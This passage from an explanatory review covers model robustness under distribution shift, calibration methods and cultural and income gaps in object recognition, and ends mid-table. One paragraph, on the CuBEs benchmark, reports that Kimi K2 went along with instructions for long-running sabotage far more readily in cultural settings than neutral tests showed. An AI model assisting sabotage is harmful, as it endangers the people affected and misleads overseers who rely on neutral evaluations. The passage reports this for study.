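A vertical band suggests underspecification, because the held-out score doesn't determine performance elsewhere. A downward slope suggests a structural conflict. In that case, a developer who always picks the highest held-out score will reject the models that work best in deployment. Teney and colleagues found some reversal in four of five other datasets. Reversals therefore occur in real data, but six datasets used to study distribution shift can't show how common reversals are.

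Wrong training labels can also reverse the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy elsewhere. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the world region was a misleading clue to the correct label, and corrupted training labels with a probability of 50%. Among networks that had memorised every label, including the wrong ones, those with higher held-out accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on ordinary satellite images. The usual positive correlation returned without the corrupted labels and, more weakly, when training stopped before the networks had memorised everything.

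To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use some irrelevant detail of the example, and a shift can disturb any such detail. In a simulation, more data made this problem worse, because a larger training set with the same error rate contains more wrong labels. An error rate of half is extreme for a whole dataset but more plausible for a small foreign part of one, such as Thai photographs labelled by Americans who don't know the gestures.

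### An upward line that hides a large group

Models with higher held-out accuracy can do better on a shifted test overall but worse on a large part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on another collection. Across the models, the correlation between held-out and shifted accuracy was 0.86. The researchers then searched for X-rays on which the relationship reversed, and found a set of 55,000, or 77% of the shifted test, with a correlation of −0.60.

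This seems impossible until one considers the size of the changes. If a model with a better held-out score loses one point on 77% of the images and gains ten on the rest, its overall accuracy still rises:

- 0.23 × 10 − 0.77 × 1 = 1.5 points

Searching for a reversal tends to produce one by chance, so the researchers checked the set on models not used in the search. Random sets of the same size still showed a positive relationship. Sets of the most frequently misclassified images showed almost no relationship, which suggests that difficult images alone don't explain the reversal. The X-rays in the selected sets differed from the full collection in patients' sex, race and medical conditions.

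Such sets made up about half of a test of toxic online comments but only 6% of a test of drawings. Among vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together and were tested without further training, better test scores still went with better performance on the selected images. Their training data may have included some of these public datasets.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) draw a stronger conclusion in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that if a shift hurts the accuracy of models that rely on misleading cues, a strong upward line shouldn't appear. Most popular benchmarks show one, so in their view these benchmarks don't test for that reliance. This is a fair criticism of the benchmarks as tests of misleading cues, but researchers who keep only the benchmarks without a line can't use them to estimate how often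 harmful shifts occur.

### Lines between language tests

Large language models' results on different datasets also follow regular curves when plotted against each other. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared over 6,000 versions of models saved at different stages of training. They measured loss, a penalty that is larger when a model gives the right text a lower probability. Loss on general web text predicted average loss on nine English benchmarks well. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve relating the two substantially, while changing the model's size or design had little effect.

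This resembles the image results. For culture, it suggests that if the pretraining data contain little about a place, a bigger model trained on the same data will probably improve along the same poor curve. However, the study didn't test other languages or countries, and average loss can hide differences between copies of a model on particular questions.

A model that does better than expected on one shifted test may do worse than expected on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of language models on natural language inference and tested them repeatedly during training on seven shifted datasets. Each time, they calculated the residual, which is the difference between a model's score on a shifted dataset and the score predicted from its held-out performance. Residuals on different datasets were sometimes positively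 correlated and sometimes negatively correlated. The sign could change with the model, even for the same pair of datasets.

One fine-tuned model scored 86.0% on one shifted dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. The tests covered a single task in English, with models of up to 32 billion weights. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a model that does unusually well in Poland will also do so in Thailand.

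Training that improves a model in one language can also make it worse in others. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared benchmark scores with people's rankings of models' answers in Basque. Average scores on Basque benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.80 with the human rankings. The average correlation was positive but not statistically significant for English benchmarks, and about zero for Spanish ones. Some English and Spanish tests had large negative correlations, because training that improved a model's Basque weakened its other languages.

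A model can also behave much worse in a cultural setting than a neutral test suggests. *CuBEs* (2026) scores unwanted behaviours from 1 to 10, in a neutral version and in versions with a cultural setting. When instructed to carry out long-running sabotage, Kimi K2, a Chinese model, scored 4.67 in the neutral version and averaged 8.31 across the cultural ones. Even if the neutral test ranked all models correctly, it would greatly understate how readily this one helps with sabotage in cultural settings.

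### Choosing with unlabelled examples

When models tie on the held-out test, the developer needs evidence from the place where people will use them. Unlabelled examples from there are often easy to collect, and *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to use them. The method measures how often pairs of models give the same answer, first on held-out data and then on shifted data. When plotting accuracy on shifted data against held-out accuracy gives a straight line, agreement between neural networks usually follows almost the same line. For satellite images, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.952 and an intercept of −0.163, compared with 0.954 and −0.121 for the agreement line.

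Suppose the company runs many London filters on unlabelled Warsaw mail and finds an agreement line with slope 0.9 and intercept −0.3. For a filter with a London score of 90%, or z = 1.28, the method predicts:

- z(Warsaw accuracy) = 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.3 = 0.85, or about 80%

The method's best version was off by an average of 1.3 points for satellite images and 5.5 for Camelyon17. The agreement line also fit poorly on Camelyon17 (R² = 0.23), so a developer would have had reason not to trust the estimate.

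The line relating test accuracy to accuracy elsewhere gives models with tied test scores the same predicted accuracy, so it can't be used alone to choose between them. The best version of the method also uses each model's agreement with the others, which favours models close to the majority. Suppose nine of ten wedding detectors rely on the dress and one relies on the ceremony. In the new country, the nine agree with one another but agree with the tenth only half the time, so the method would rank the tenth last even though it is the only good detector.

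This weakness seems to affect other methods that work without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that these methods failed when groups differed in a misleading cue that was strongly tied to the answer, as the dress is to weddings in the training photographs. According to *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), the copies of a fine-tuned model must also differ enough on the shifted data, and some ways of varying the fine-tuning don't achieve this.

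All these methods also assume that the right answer to each input stays the same. The filters would agree equally often on Warsaw mail whatever the Warsaw staff thought of the messages, so their agreement can't reveal concept shift.

### Choosing with a few local labels

A small number of labels can be much more useful if they settle a disagreement between candidate models. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train one network with several output layers, called heads. Each head must fit the labelled training data, while a penalty pushes the heads to give statistically independent answers on unlabelled examples from the target population. For the wedding detector, one head might learn to recognise the ceremony and another the dress. The developer then asks for labels on the photographs where the heads disagree most, such as one of a bride in red, and keeps the head with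 the most correct answers.

In tests where a misleading cue matched the label in every training example, this method did better with four target labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. The experiments usually used two heads and 16 labels. If the better of two heads is right on 75% of the photographs they disagree about, labeling 16 of those at random would identify it 98% of the time, and labeling four would identify it 84% of the time. If the heads disagree on only one photograph in ten, a developer who labels photographs at random needs to label about 160 to get 16 useful ones.

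The method assumes that the target population contains the same kinds of cases as the training data in different proportions, and that one of the heads works well on that population. It therefore suits underspecification but not structural conflict. In a structural conflict, the best model for the new country would fit the training data less well, so training would push the heads away from that model.

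Companies often want to choose among models they already have rather than train new ones. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called CODA, which uses the models' agreements and disagreements to decide which target examples to label. After each label, CODA updates its estimate of which model is best. On a collection of 26 tasks, it reduced the labelling needed to find the best model by more than 70% compared with the previous leading method.

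Developers can use local labels to detect concept shift if the labellers know the local standard. If all the candidate models make the same mistake, developers should spend the labelling budget on new training examples instead.

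## Confidence under shift: the Ovadia experiments

A mail filter that fails in Warsaw does less harm if its confidence also falls there, because the company can then send the low-confidence messages to a person. This works only if the filter gives low confidence to the messages it gets wrong, including kinds missing from its training data. Ovadia and colleagues tested seven ways of estimating confidence on data that they shifted increasingly far from the training distribution.

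### Two measures of confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A single answer is either right or wrong, so calibration is a property of a model on a whole dataset, as Valdenegro-Toro points out.

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Suppose the filter gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 70 are right, and 100 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 55 are right:

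- ECE = 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.125

The filter's confidence is therefore off by 12.5 percentage points on average.

A perfect ECE of zero doesn't make confidence useful, and calibration, like accuracy, can be excellent on P and poor on Q. The London filter was right on 90% of messages overall but on only half of those from Polish colleagues. If it gave every message a confidence of 0.9, its ECE in London would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone find an error. In an office where every message resembled those of the Polish colleagues, its ECE would be 0.40.

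The Brier score also takes into account how well the model separates likely answers from unlikely ones. For each example, it adds up the squared differences between the probabilities the model gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. If the filter gives "rude" a probability of 0.9 and "polite" 0.1, the score is:

- if the message is rude: (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02
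- if the message is polite: (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62

Lower scores are better. The 200 answers above average 0.50, the same score a filter would get by always giving both labels a probability of 0.5. The filter is right on 62.5% of the messages, but its overconfidence cancels that advantage. If it gave the same answers with confidences of 0.70 and 0.55, it would score 0.46.

ECE is also unreliable on small samples. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain that bins with few answers push the estimate upwards. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 25 answers with 80% confidence, chance alone typically produces a gap of about six percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. With 2,500 answers, the gap is about 0.6 points. A high ECE for a small minority in a test set may therefore be partly noise.

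### Raw confidence and six alternatives

The last layer of a classifier scores each possible answer, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The largest probability is the raw confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the time were badly overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the penalty it minimizes by making the network more confident about them. During part of one network's training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities became less accurate.

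Guo and colleagues recommended a simple repair called temperature scaling. It divides every score z by the same number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

- probability of answer i = exp(zᵢ / T) / sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all answers j

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even without changing their order, so accuracy stays the same. Developers choose the temperature using held-out examples. For the 200 answers above, a temperature of 2.5 turns a confidence of 0.9 into 0.71 and 0.6 into 0.54, which lowers the ECE from 0.125 to about 0.008. However, Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out examples and the test data come from the same distribution. If Warsaw mail needs a higher temperature than London mail, developers can't learn this from the London examples.

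The other five methods average many predictions, which lowers confidence when the predictions conflict:

- Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. In this version it also does so in use, runs each input through the network many times and averages the results.
- Variational inference learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. It then draws many sets of weights and averages their predictions.
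- Last-layer dropout and last-layer variational inference apply these two ideas only to the final layer, which is cheaper.
- A deep ensemble is several copies of a network that developers train separately from different random seeds. Ovadia and colleagues used ten copies, which takes ten times as much computing both in training and in use.

### Rotated digits, blurred photographs and advertising clicks

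Ovadia and colleagues began with handwritten digits, which they rotated or moved sideways by increasing amounts. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 16 kinds of image corruption, such as blur, each at five strengths. These changes are covariate shifts because they alter the images without changing the correct labels.

The researchers trained another model to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics and tested it on posts about ten other topics. The largest dataset had 37 million records of online advertisements, and the model had to predict from each record whether a user would click. To shift these data, the researchers replaced a growing share of the categories in each record with random ones.

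Some tests used inputs for which every answer the model could give was wrong. The digit classifier received letters, for example, and the CIFAR-10 classifier, which recognises animals and vehicles, received pictures of house numbers. A classifier can do well on such inputs only by assigning low confidence to every answer.

### Calibration on shifted data

The table gives the median ECE across the shifted versions of each dataset. The figure in brackets is the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

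| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertising clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.127 (0.288) | 0.102 (0.164) | 0.097 (0.135) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 (0.180) | 0.072 (0.129) | 0.113 (0.149) |
| Dropout | 0.034 (0.174) | 0.043 (0.109) | 0.085 (0.116) |
| Variational inference | 0.064 (0.187) | not tested | 0.254 (0.254) |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 (0.292) | 0.071 (0.123) | 0.100 (0.136) |
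| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 (0.275) | 0.106 (0.148) | 0.127 (0.162) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 (0.110) | 0.032 (0.053) | 0.100 (0.141) |

Accuracy and the quality of the confidence estimates both fell as the shift grew, for every method. Temperature scaling still helped on corrupted photographs, but on ImageNet it helped much less than a deep ensemble did. Ensembles had their largest advantage on the most severely corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, dropout had a slightly lower median ECE than the ensemble, but its upper quartile was 0.174, compared with 0.110 for the ensemble.

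On advertising clicks, temperature scaling made calibration worse, with a median ECE of 0.113 compared with 0.097 for raw confidence. A temperature that suited the familiar records was wrong for the shifted ones. The ensemble did not improve the median ECE either, but it had the best median Brier score, at 0.366, compared with 0.385 for raw confidence and 0.391 after temperature scaling.

Results on familiar data did not reliably predict which method would work best under shift. Variational inference was the least accurate method on ordinary digits, but it had by far the best Brier score on heavily shifted digits. It was hard to train on larger problems, though, and did very badly on the advertising data.

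Most methods were highly confident about inputs that belonged to none of the classes they were trained on. Digit classifiers shown letters often chose a digit with near certainty. Among the newsgroup models, only ensembles were consistently less certain about unfamiliar topics than familiar ones. The researchers also trained classifiers to identify ten classes of bacteria from DNA, then tested them with DNA from 60 other classes mixed in. Ensembles did best, but they were right less than 65% of the time even when their confidence was at least 90%.

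An ensemble of five networks gave most of the gain, though going up to 50 still helped. To check whether ensembles did better only because they contain more weights, the researchers trained single networks with twice as many filters (the units that detect patterns in an image). Under medium or strong shifts, these were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the ordinary networks.

### What disagreement reveals

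The members of a deep ensemble are samples from F*, the set of models that a pipeline could return with practically the same held-out score. When their predictions for an input differ, training has not determined the answer for that input.

Suppose an ensemble contains two wedding detectors, one that relies on the ceremony and one that relies on the white dress. For a photograph like those in the training set, both give a 95% probability that it shows a wedding, so the average is also 95%. For a wedding with a bride in red, the first gives 95% and the second 5%, so the average is 50%. Averaging doesn't recover the right answer, but the company can use the low confidence as a sign that a person should look at the photograph.

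*Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles* (2019) shows the same effect in a simple simulation. Several networks were trained on noisy points from a wave-shaped curve, with inputs only between −1 and 0 and between 1 and 2. The networks disagreed most below −1 and above 2, where the data did not determine how the curve continues. The paper also presents a way to estimate this disagreement from a single trained network, without training many.

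The gap between 0 and 1 contained no training points either, yet the strongest disagreement was elsewhere. Missing data therefore don't always produce strong disagreement, possibly because networks of the same design fill a gap in similar ways.

An ensemble of wedding detectors gives no warning if every member relies on the dress. Ten such detectors would each give the red-dress wedding a 5% probability of being a wedding, and the ensemble would reject it with 95% confidence. If one of the ten relied on the ceremony instead, the ensemble's confidence in the wrong answer would still be 86%. Adding members helps only if the pipeline sometimes produces a detector that uses the ceremony.

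In the bacteria test, no member of the ensemble had learned the 60 unfamiliar classes, but the ensemble still often assigned their DNA to one of the ten known classes with high confidence. The averaged prediction of ten networks can exceed 90% confidence only if nearly all of them favour the same answer.

### Members that share a pretrained network

Developers now often start from one pretrained network and train only a small part of it for each task. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with 16 image networks, half of them pretrained on satellite or aerial images. They kept each network fixed, trained a simple classifier on top, and added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the satellite images used for testing. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud, and almost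 every model became overconfident.

Temperature scaling made almost no difference under moderate cloud. For the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the average ECE was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

Each ensemble consisted of five classifiers on top of the same fixed network, so all five lacked whatever that network had failed to learn. The ensembles reduced the error somewhat under moderate cloud, but most of it remained. For one network, Prithvi, the ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 under moderate cloud but raised it by 0.027 under the heaviest. This setup is closer to fine-tuning one pretrained model several times than to a full deep ensemble, in which every layer starts from a different seed.

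Lehmann and colleagues also checked whether a user could avoid errors by setting aside the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence. On clear pictures this raised accuracy on the remaining answers, but the benefit shrank towards zero as the corruption increased, and for a few models accuracy fell. The Warsaw office's plan to have a person handle the messages the model is least confident about could fail in the same way.

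### One larger network instead of several

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, agree that an ensemble is better than its individual members, but argue that one larger network can do the same job. They define the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities. For an ensemble, this splits into two parts:

- uncertainty of the average = disagreement between members + average uncertainty of a single member
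- for the bride in red: 0.500 = 0.405 + 0.095

Disagreement here is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the possible answers. Each wedding detector is nearly certain on its own, so almost all of the ensemble's uncertainty comes from disagreement between them. If ensembles generally give this extra warning on unfamiliar data, members should disagree more on shifted images than on ordinary ones, even when individual members are equally uncertain about both.

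Abe and colleagues found that ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images overall, but the difference nearly vanished when the researchers compared images with the same single-member uncertainty. The ensemble's disagreement therefore added little information about the shift beyond what a single network's uncertainty already provided.

They also compared an ensemble of four ordinary networks with one much wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on the newer test set that Recht and colleagues built for it. The two approaches mostly improved predictions on the same images, with a correlation of 0.76 on the newer set. Across many models, ensembles and single networks followed the same linear relationship between performance on familiar data and performance on shifted data.

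This can be consistent with the finding that doubling the filters brought no benefit, because the two comparisons differ. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the size of their network and measured the effect, whereas Abe and colleagues chose a single network that performed as well as the ensemble on familiar data. Some larger networks can match an ensemble, but greater size doesn't guarantee it. Abe and colleagues recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a model when a good enough single network is hard to train.

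Their result is also limited evidence about hidden cultural failures. Two of their main shifts were the newer CIFAR-10 test set and ImageNet photographs in the CIFAR-10 categories. On both, held-out accuracy predicts shifted accuracy almost perfectly, so models with equal held-out accuracy have similar overall accuracy after the shift. A shift that separates two cues, such as the ceremony and the dress, could make ensemble members confidently disagree, but these tests can't show how common such conflicts are.

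Researchers also disagree about what an ensemble is in theory. In Bayesian statistics, the ideal prediction averages over all models, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand and how well they fit the data. Abe and colleagues argue that ensemble members are a biased sample from this weighted set, because their disagreement doesn't rise on shifted data as it should. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that ensembles do this averaging exactly if the data also determine the starting plausibilities. Even then, the average can't include a detector that the pipeline never produces.

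### Are newer networks better calibrated?

Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image models from 16 families and found that the newest designs of the time, including vision transformers, were better calibrated than older networks and lost calibration more slowly on corrupted images. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on familiar images but better calibrated under strong shifts. Increasing the number of pretraining images from 1.3 million to 300 million raised accuracy but did not consistently improve calibration.

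They also asked whether a user who can set aside low-confidence answers should prefer an accurate model or a well-calibrated one. In one comparison, one model's error rate was 8 percentage points lower and the other's ECE was 0.009 lower. The more accurate model did better overall unless the user set aside more than about 70% of the answers. Both models were fairly well calibrated, so the result doesn't apply to a model whose ECE rises to 0.4 in a new setting.

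In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that recent designs were underconfident on familiar images. One of them, ConvNeXt, was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated (ECE of 0.038).

On the newer ImageNet test set from Recht and colleagues, the recent networks' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' ECE rose. ECE can fall even if a network doesn't detect the shift. If a model has 77% confidence and 86% accuracy, a shift that lowers its accuracy to 77% without changing its confidence will make it look perfectly calibrated. A further drop in accuracy would make it overconfident.

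Correcting the underconfidence can remove this accidental protection. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016. But for EVA, another recent network, it raised the ECE by 0.018 on strongly corrupted images and by 0.034 on the most corrupted ones. Hekler and colleagues also found that results from large web collections carried over poorly to medical images, where both old and new convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers.

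The broadest recent comparison is *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), which covers 420 models trained on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as wildlife cameras in new places and retina photographs from different equipment and locations. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated under shift than their individual members, whichever correction the researchers used. Fine-tuning large pretrained models also helped, and combining it with ensembling gave the best results.

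For single models, the researchers modified temperature scaling by adding unrelated pictures of textures to the held-out images used to choose the temperature, about one for every ten. This improved calibration under shift but often worsened it on familiar data. For ensembles, the texture pictures often did harm, and applying ordinary temperature scaling to each member before averaging worked better.

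It remains unclear whether developers can use a model's results on familiar data to predict how well calibrated it will be under shift. Minderer and colleagues found that the designs that were best calibrated on ordinary ImageNet pictures were also the best calibrated under several natural shifts. Lehmann and colleagues found almost no such relationship under moderate cloud, with a rank correlation of 0.07. That estimate is rough because it comes from only sixteen networks, but the relationship also weakened as sensor noise and blur increased. A company that plans to rely on a filter's confidence in Warsaw therefore has to measure the filter's calibration on Warsaw messages.

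### Confidence when the right answer changes

Ovadia and colleagues didn't compare countries, languages or communities, so none of the shifts they tested was cultural. Roschewitz and colleagues studied shifts to new camera locations and medical equipment, which are closer to moving a model between places, but the right answer for each image still doesn't depend on local custom.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that neither Ovadia and colleagues nor two later studies of calibration examined a change in the labels people give. This is a serious omission for culture. "Sit down and eat" contains only common words, so nothing in it is unfamiliar to a filter trained in London. If the London annotators consistently called such messages rude, every member of an ensemble would learn to do the same, and their average would be confidently wrong in Warsaw.

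The hate-speech labels in CREHate suggest how large this error could be. A model that reproduced the South African labels with full confidence would have an ECE of zero in South Africa and 0.26 in Singapore, where the majority agreed with 74.0% of those labels. An ensemble of such models would have the same ECE, because its members would never disagree. A developer would need labels from both countries to lower the model's confidence on the disputed posts.

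## Recognising objects in homes around the world

Household objects are a simpler case than hate speech or table manners, because people in different countries mostly agree on what a stove or a bar of soap is. Image classifiers still recognise these objects better in some homes than in others. DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) measured the difference in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* using Dollar Street, a collection of pictures that a team of photographers took in 264 homes across 54 countries. Each picture is labelled with the object's name, the country and the family's monthly income in US dollars, adjusted for local prices.

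The researchers tested one research network and the commercial services that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai offered in February 2019. For 117 kinds of object, human judges checked whether any of a system's first five guesses matched the label. All six systems did worse on the poorer homes. Their average accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with a monthly income below $50 than for those above $3,500, and about 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. These systems are long out of date, but later models have the same weakness.

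### Unfamiliar soap and familiar toothbrushes

One picture shows soap in a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month. All six systems labelled it as food, such as cheese, bread or spam. Toothbrushes look much the same everywhere, but people without a bathroom keep them somewhere else, and the classifiers may have learned to rely on bathroom backgrounds to recognise them. Unfamiliar soap and unfamiliar settings are both covariate shifts, but the first calls for training pictures of new kinds of soap, and the second for pictures of ordinary toothbrushes in new places.

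In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) set out to separate an object's appearance from its setting. Annotators compared each of about 14,000 Dollar Street images with three typical images of the same type of object and marked which of 16 factors made it different. Some factors, such as texture and shape, describe the object. Others, such as background, dark lighting and occlusion (when something hides part of the object), describe the scene.

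Most factors were about equally common at all income levels. The clear exception was texture, which annotators marked on 10.2% of images from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes. The researchers then calculated how strongly each factor went with mistakes:

- error ratio = (share of errors with the factor − share of all images with the factor) / share of all images with the factor

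They applied this to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures. Its accuracy was up to 25.7 points lower for low-income homes than for high-income ones. In low-income homes, texture had the highest error ratio, at 1.7, and occlusion and dark lighting also ranked high. The pattern depended on the object. For sofas in African homes, texture had an error ratio of 7.2, while for bathrooms and showers the background mattered most.

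Texture can't be the whole explanation. An error ratio of 1.7 means that a factor is 2.7 times as common among errors as among all images, so unusual texture was present in at most about 28% of CLIP's errors in low-income homes (2.7 × 10.2%). A network trained to rely less on texture was 4.1 points more accurate on low-income images with unusual texture, but only 0.8 points more accurate overall.

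Some of the link between factors and errors also comes from the method itself. The "typical" images were the ones that a standard network classified correctly with the most confidence, so differing from them partly means differing from images that are easy for such networks.

### When a pot is a refrigerator

Some of Dollar Street's labels describe what an object is for. DeVries and colleagues mention that in poorer homes a "refrigerator" may be a pot or pan that the family uses to cool things. A classifier that answers "pot" gets no credit, although many people would accept the answer. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) relabels the collection by function, grouping objects that do the same job even if they look different. A test can label objects consistently worldwide by either function or appearance, but if it mixes the two, it will mark some reasonable answers wrong.

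Gustafson and colleagues checked whether the labels meant different things in different regions. Their annotators had disputed the labels of 2,476 images, or 18.1% of those they saw, so the researchers showed these images to people in several countries. People from the region where a picture was taken rejected the label 49.1% of the time, and people from other regions 46.8%. Local people were no more willing to accept the labels than outsiders, which is good evidence against a large concept shift.

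It also suggests that close to 9% of the labels are doubtful, because 18.1% were disputed and about half of the judgements on those went against the label. The most disputed labels included toilet paper, refrigerators and toothbrushes. If doubtful labels are more common in poor homes, the measured income gap is somewhat larger than the real one.

### Ninety-eight models and two collections

Better models might be expected to close these gaps. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 models, from older networks to versions of CLIP, on Dollar Street and on GeoDE. GeoDE has about 61,000 pictures of 40 kinds of object, which people in six world regions took for the collection. The researchers used two measures:

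- progress rate = percentage points gained on a test for each point gained on ImageNet (the slope of a line through all the models)
- geographic disparity = accuracy in the best region − accuracy in the worst region

| Test | Progress rate | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| New ImageNet test set | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| Sketches | 1.37 | 0.75 |
| Artistic versions of objects | 1.50 | 0.74 |
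| ObjectNet | 1.46 | 0.90 |

The last three are standard tests of performance on shifted data, with an average progress rate of 1.44. A model that gains 10 points on ImageNet therefore gains about 14 points on these tests on average, but only about 5 on Dollar Street.

The high R² for Dollar Street means that ImageNet accuracy is still a good guide to which model will do better in people's homes. *STAMP* (2026) found the same on a 1,600-image version of Dollar Street, with a rank correlation of 0.902. Improving a model's ImageNet score usually helps these households, though slowly.

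Part of the low progress rate may come from the scoring. Richards and colleagues matched Dollar Street's 96 kinds of object to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Where the match is poor, even an excellent model will appear to make mistakes, which lowers the measured rate of progress. Poor matches alone would not explain why accuracy on European homes rose almost twice as fast as accuracy on African ones.

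Because of this difference, the disparity on Dollar Street more than tripled between the weakest models and the best. The tripling overstates the problem, because a model that recognises very little anywhere has a small gap, and accuracy on African homes did rise. Among more capable models, the change was modest, with an average disparity of 14.5 points for the older ResNet models and 17.0 for the best CLIP model. Still, years of progress had not narrowed the gap. *STAMP* likewise found that better models gained more on higher-income homes.

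On GeoDE, accuracy improved at similar rates in all regions, and the best CLIP model's disparity was only 6.5 points. Income probably explains much of the contrast between GeoDE and Dollar Street. By Gustafson and colleagues' count, 55% of the African images in Dollar Street came from low-income homes, while none of the European ones did, so the gap between continents on Dollar Street is partly a gap between rich and poor. GeoDE probably includes few of the poorest homes, because its contributors had to be able to take and upload pictures themselves.

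### Retraining only the last layer

Richards and colleagues found no sign that larger models or larger training sets reduced the disparity, but training on more relevant images did reduce it. They took a network trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer on Dollar Street's training images.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Dollar Street | 23.5% | 76.8% |
| Disparity on Dollar Street | 17.1 points | 5.5 points |
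| Accuracy on GeoDE | 65.4% | 77.0% |
| Disparity on GeoDE | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |

The disparity fell by 68% on Dollar Street and 66% on GeoDE. The large accuracy gain on Dollar Street surely comes partly from learning that dataset's naming conventions. The GeoDE result is better evidence, because the network improved there without being trained on any GeoDE images.

The last layer only combines features that earlier layers have extracted. The network must therefore already have had features that could tell these objects apart, but training on ImageNet had not linked those features to the right names. This could be underspecification if the retrained layer would do as well on ImageNet as the original. The researchers compared the two layers only on the household pictures, so the experiment doesn't settle that. It does show that the missing data can be fairly easy to supply.

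### English captions and the landmark test

Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest evidence, in *No Filter*, that a better benchmark score can go with worse cultural performance. They studied SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text. The two networks are trained to give matching outputs for a picture and its caption. The model can then classify a new picture without further training by comparing it with the names of the possible answers and picking the closest. This is called zero-shot classification.

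Developers commonly keep only the pictures with English captions. To measure the effect of this filter, the researchers trained models of the same size, for the same number of steps, on three versions of a web collection: the part with English captions, the whole collection in its original languages, and the whole collection with captions translated into English. The table gives average accuracy over three random seeds.

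| Test | English only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Landmarks | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |

Training on English-only data instead of translated worldwide data raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered accuracy by 5.6 points on a landmark test of 1,542 pictures of 884 places in 84 countries. The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal. A team that chose between these models by ImageNet score would pick the one that is worse at recognising landmarks around the world.

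Models with better ImageNet scores have been found to do better on Dollar Street too, but changing the training data can make a model depart from this trend. The English filter does this by improving results on the kinds of picture that ImageNet contains while removing many others from the training data.

The choice of data affects accuracy on household objects more in poor homes than the averages show. With English-only data, accuracy on Dollar Street was 29.9% for homes living on up to $200 a month and 62.4% for the richest group, a gap of 32.5 points. Translated worldwide data reduced the gap to 27.4 points.

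The problem did not show up on Crossmodal-3600, a multilingual test set with 100 pictures from each of 36 language regions. When the captions were in English, Pouget and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of model. Tourists seem to have taken most of the pictures from non-Western countries, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world show cars. A test set that covers many languages can therefore include little that is specific to the places where people speak them.

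### Can one model do well on both?

Pouget and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of the two datasets. "Worldwide" in this table means the translated version.

| Training | ImageNet | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|
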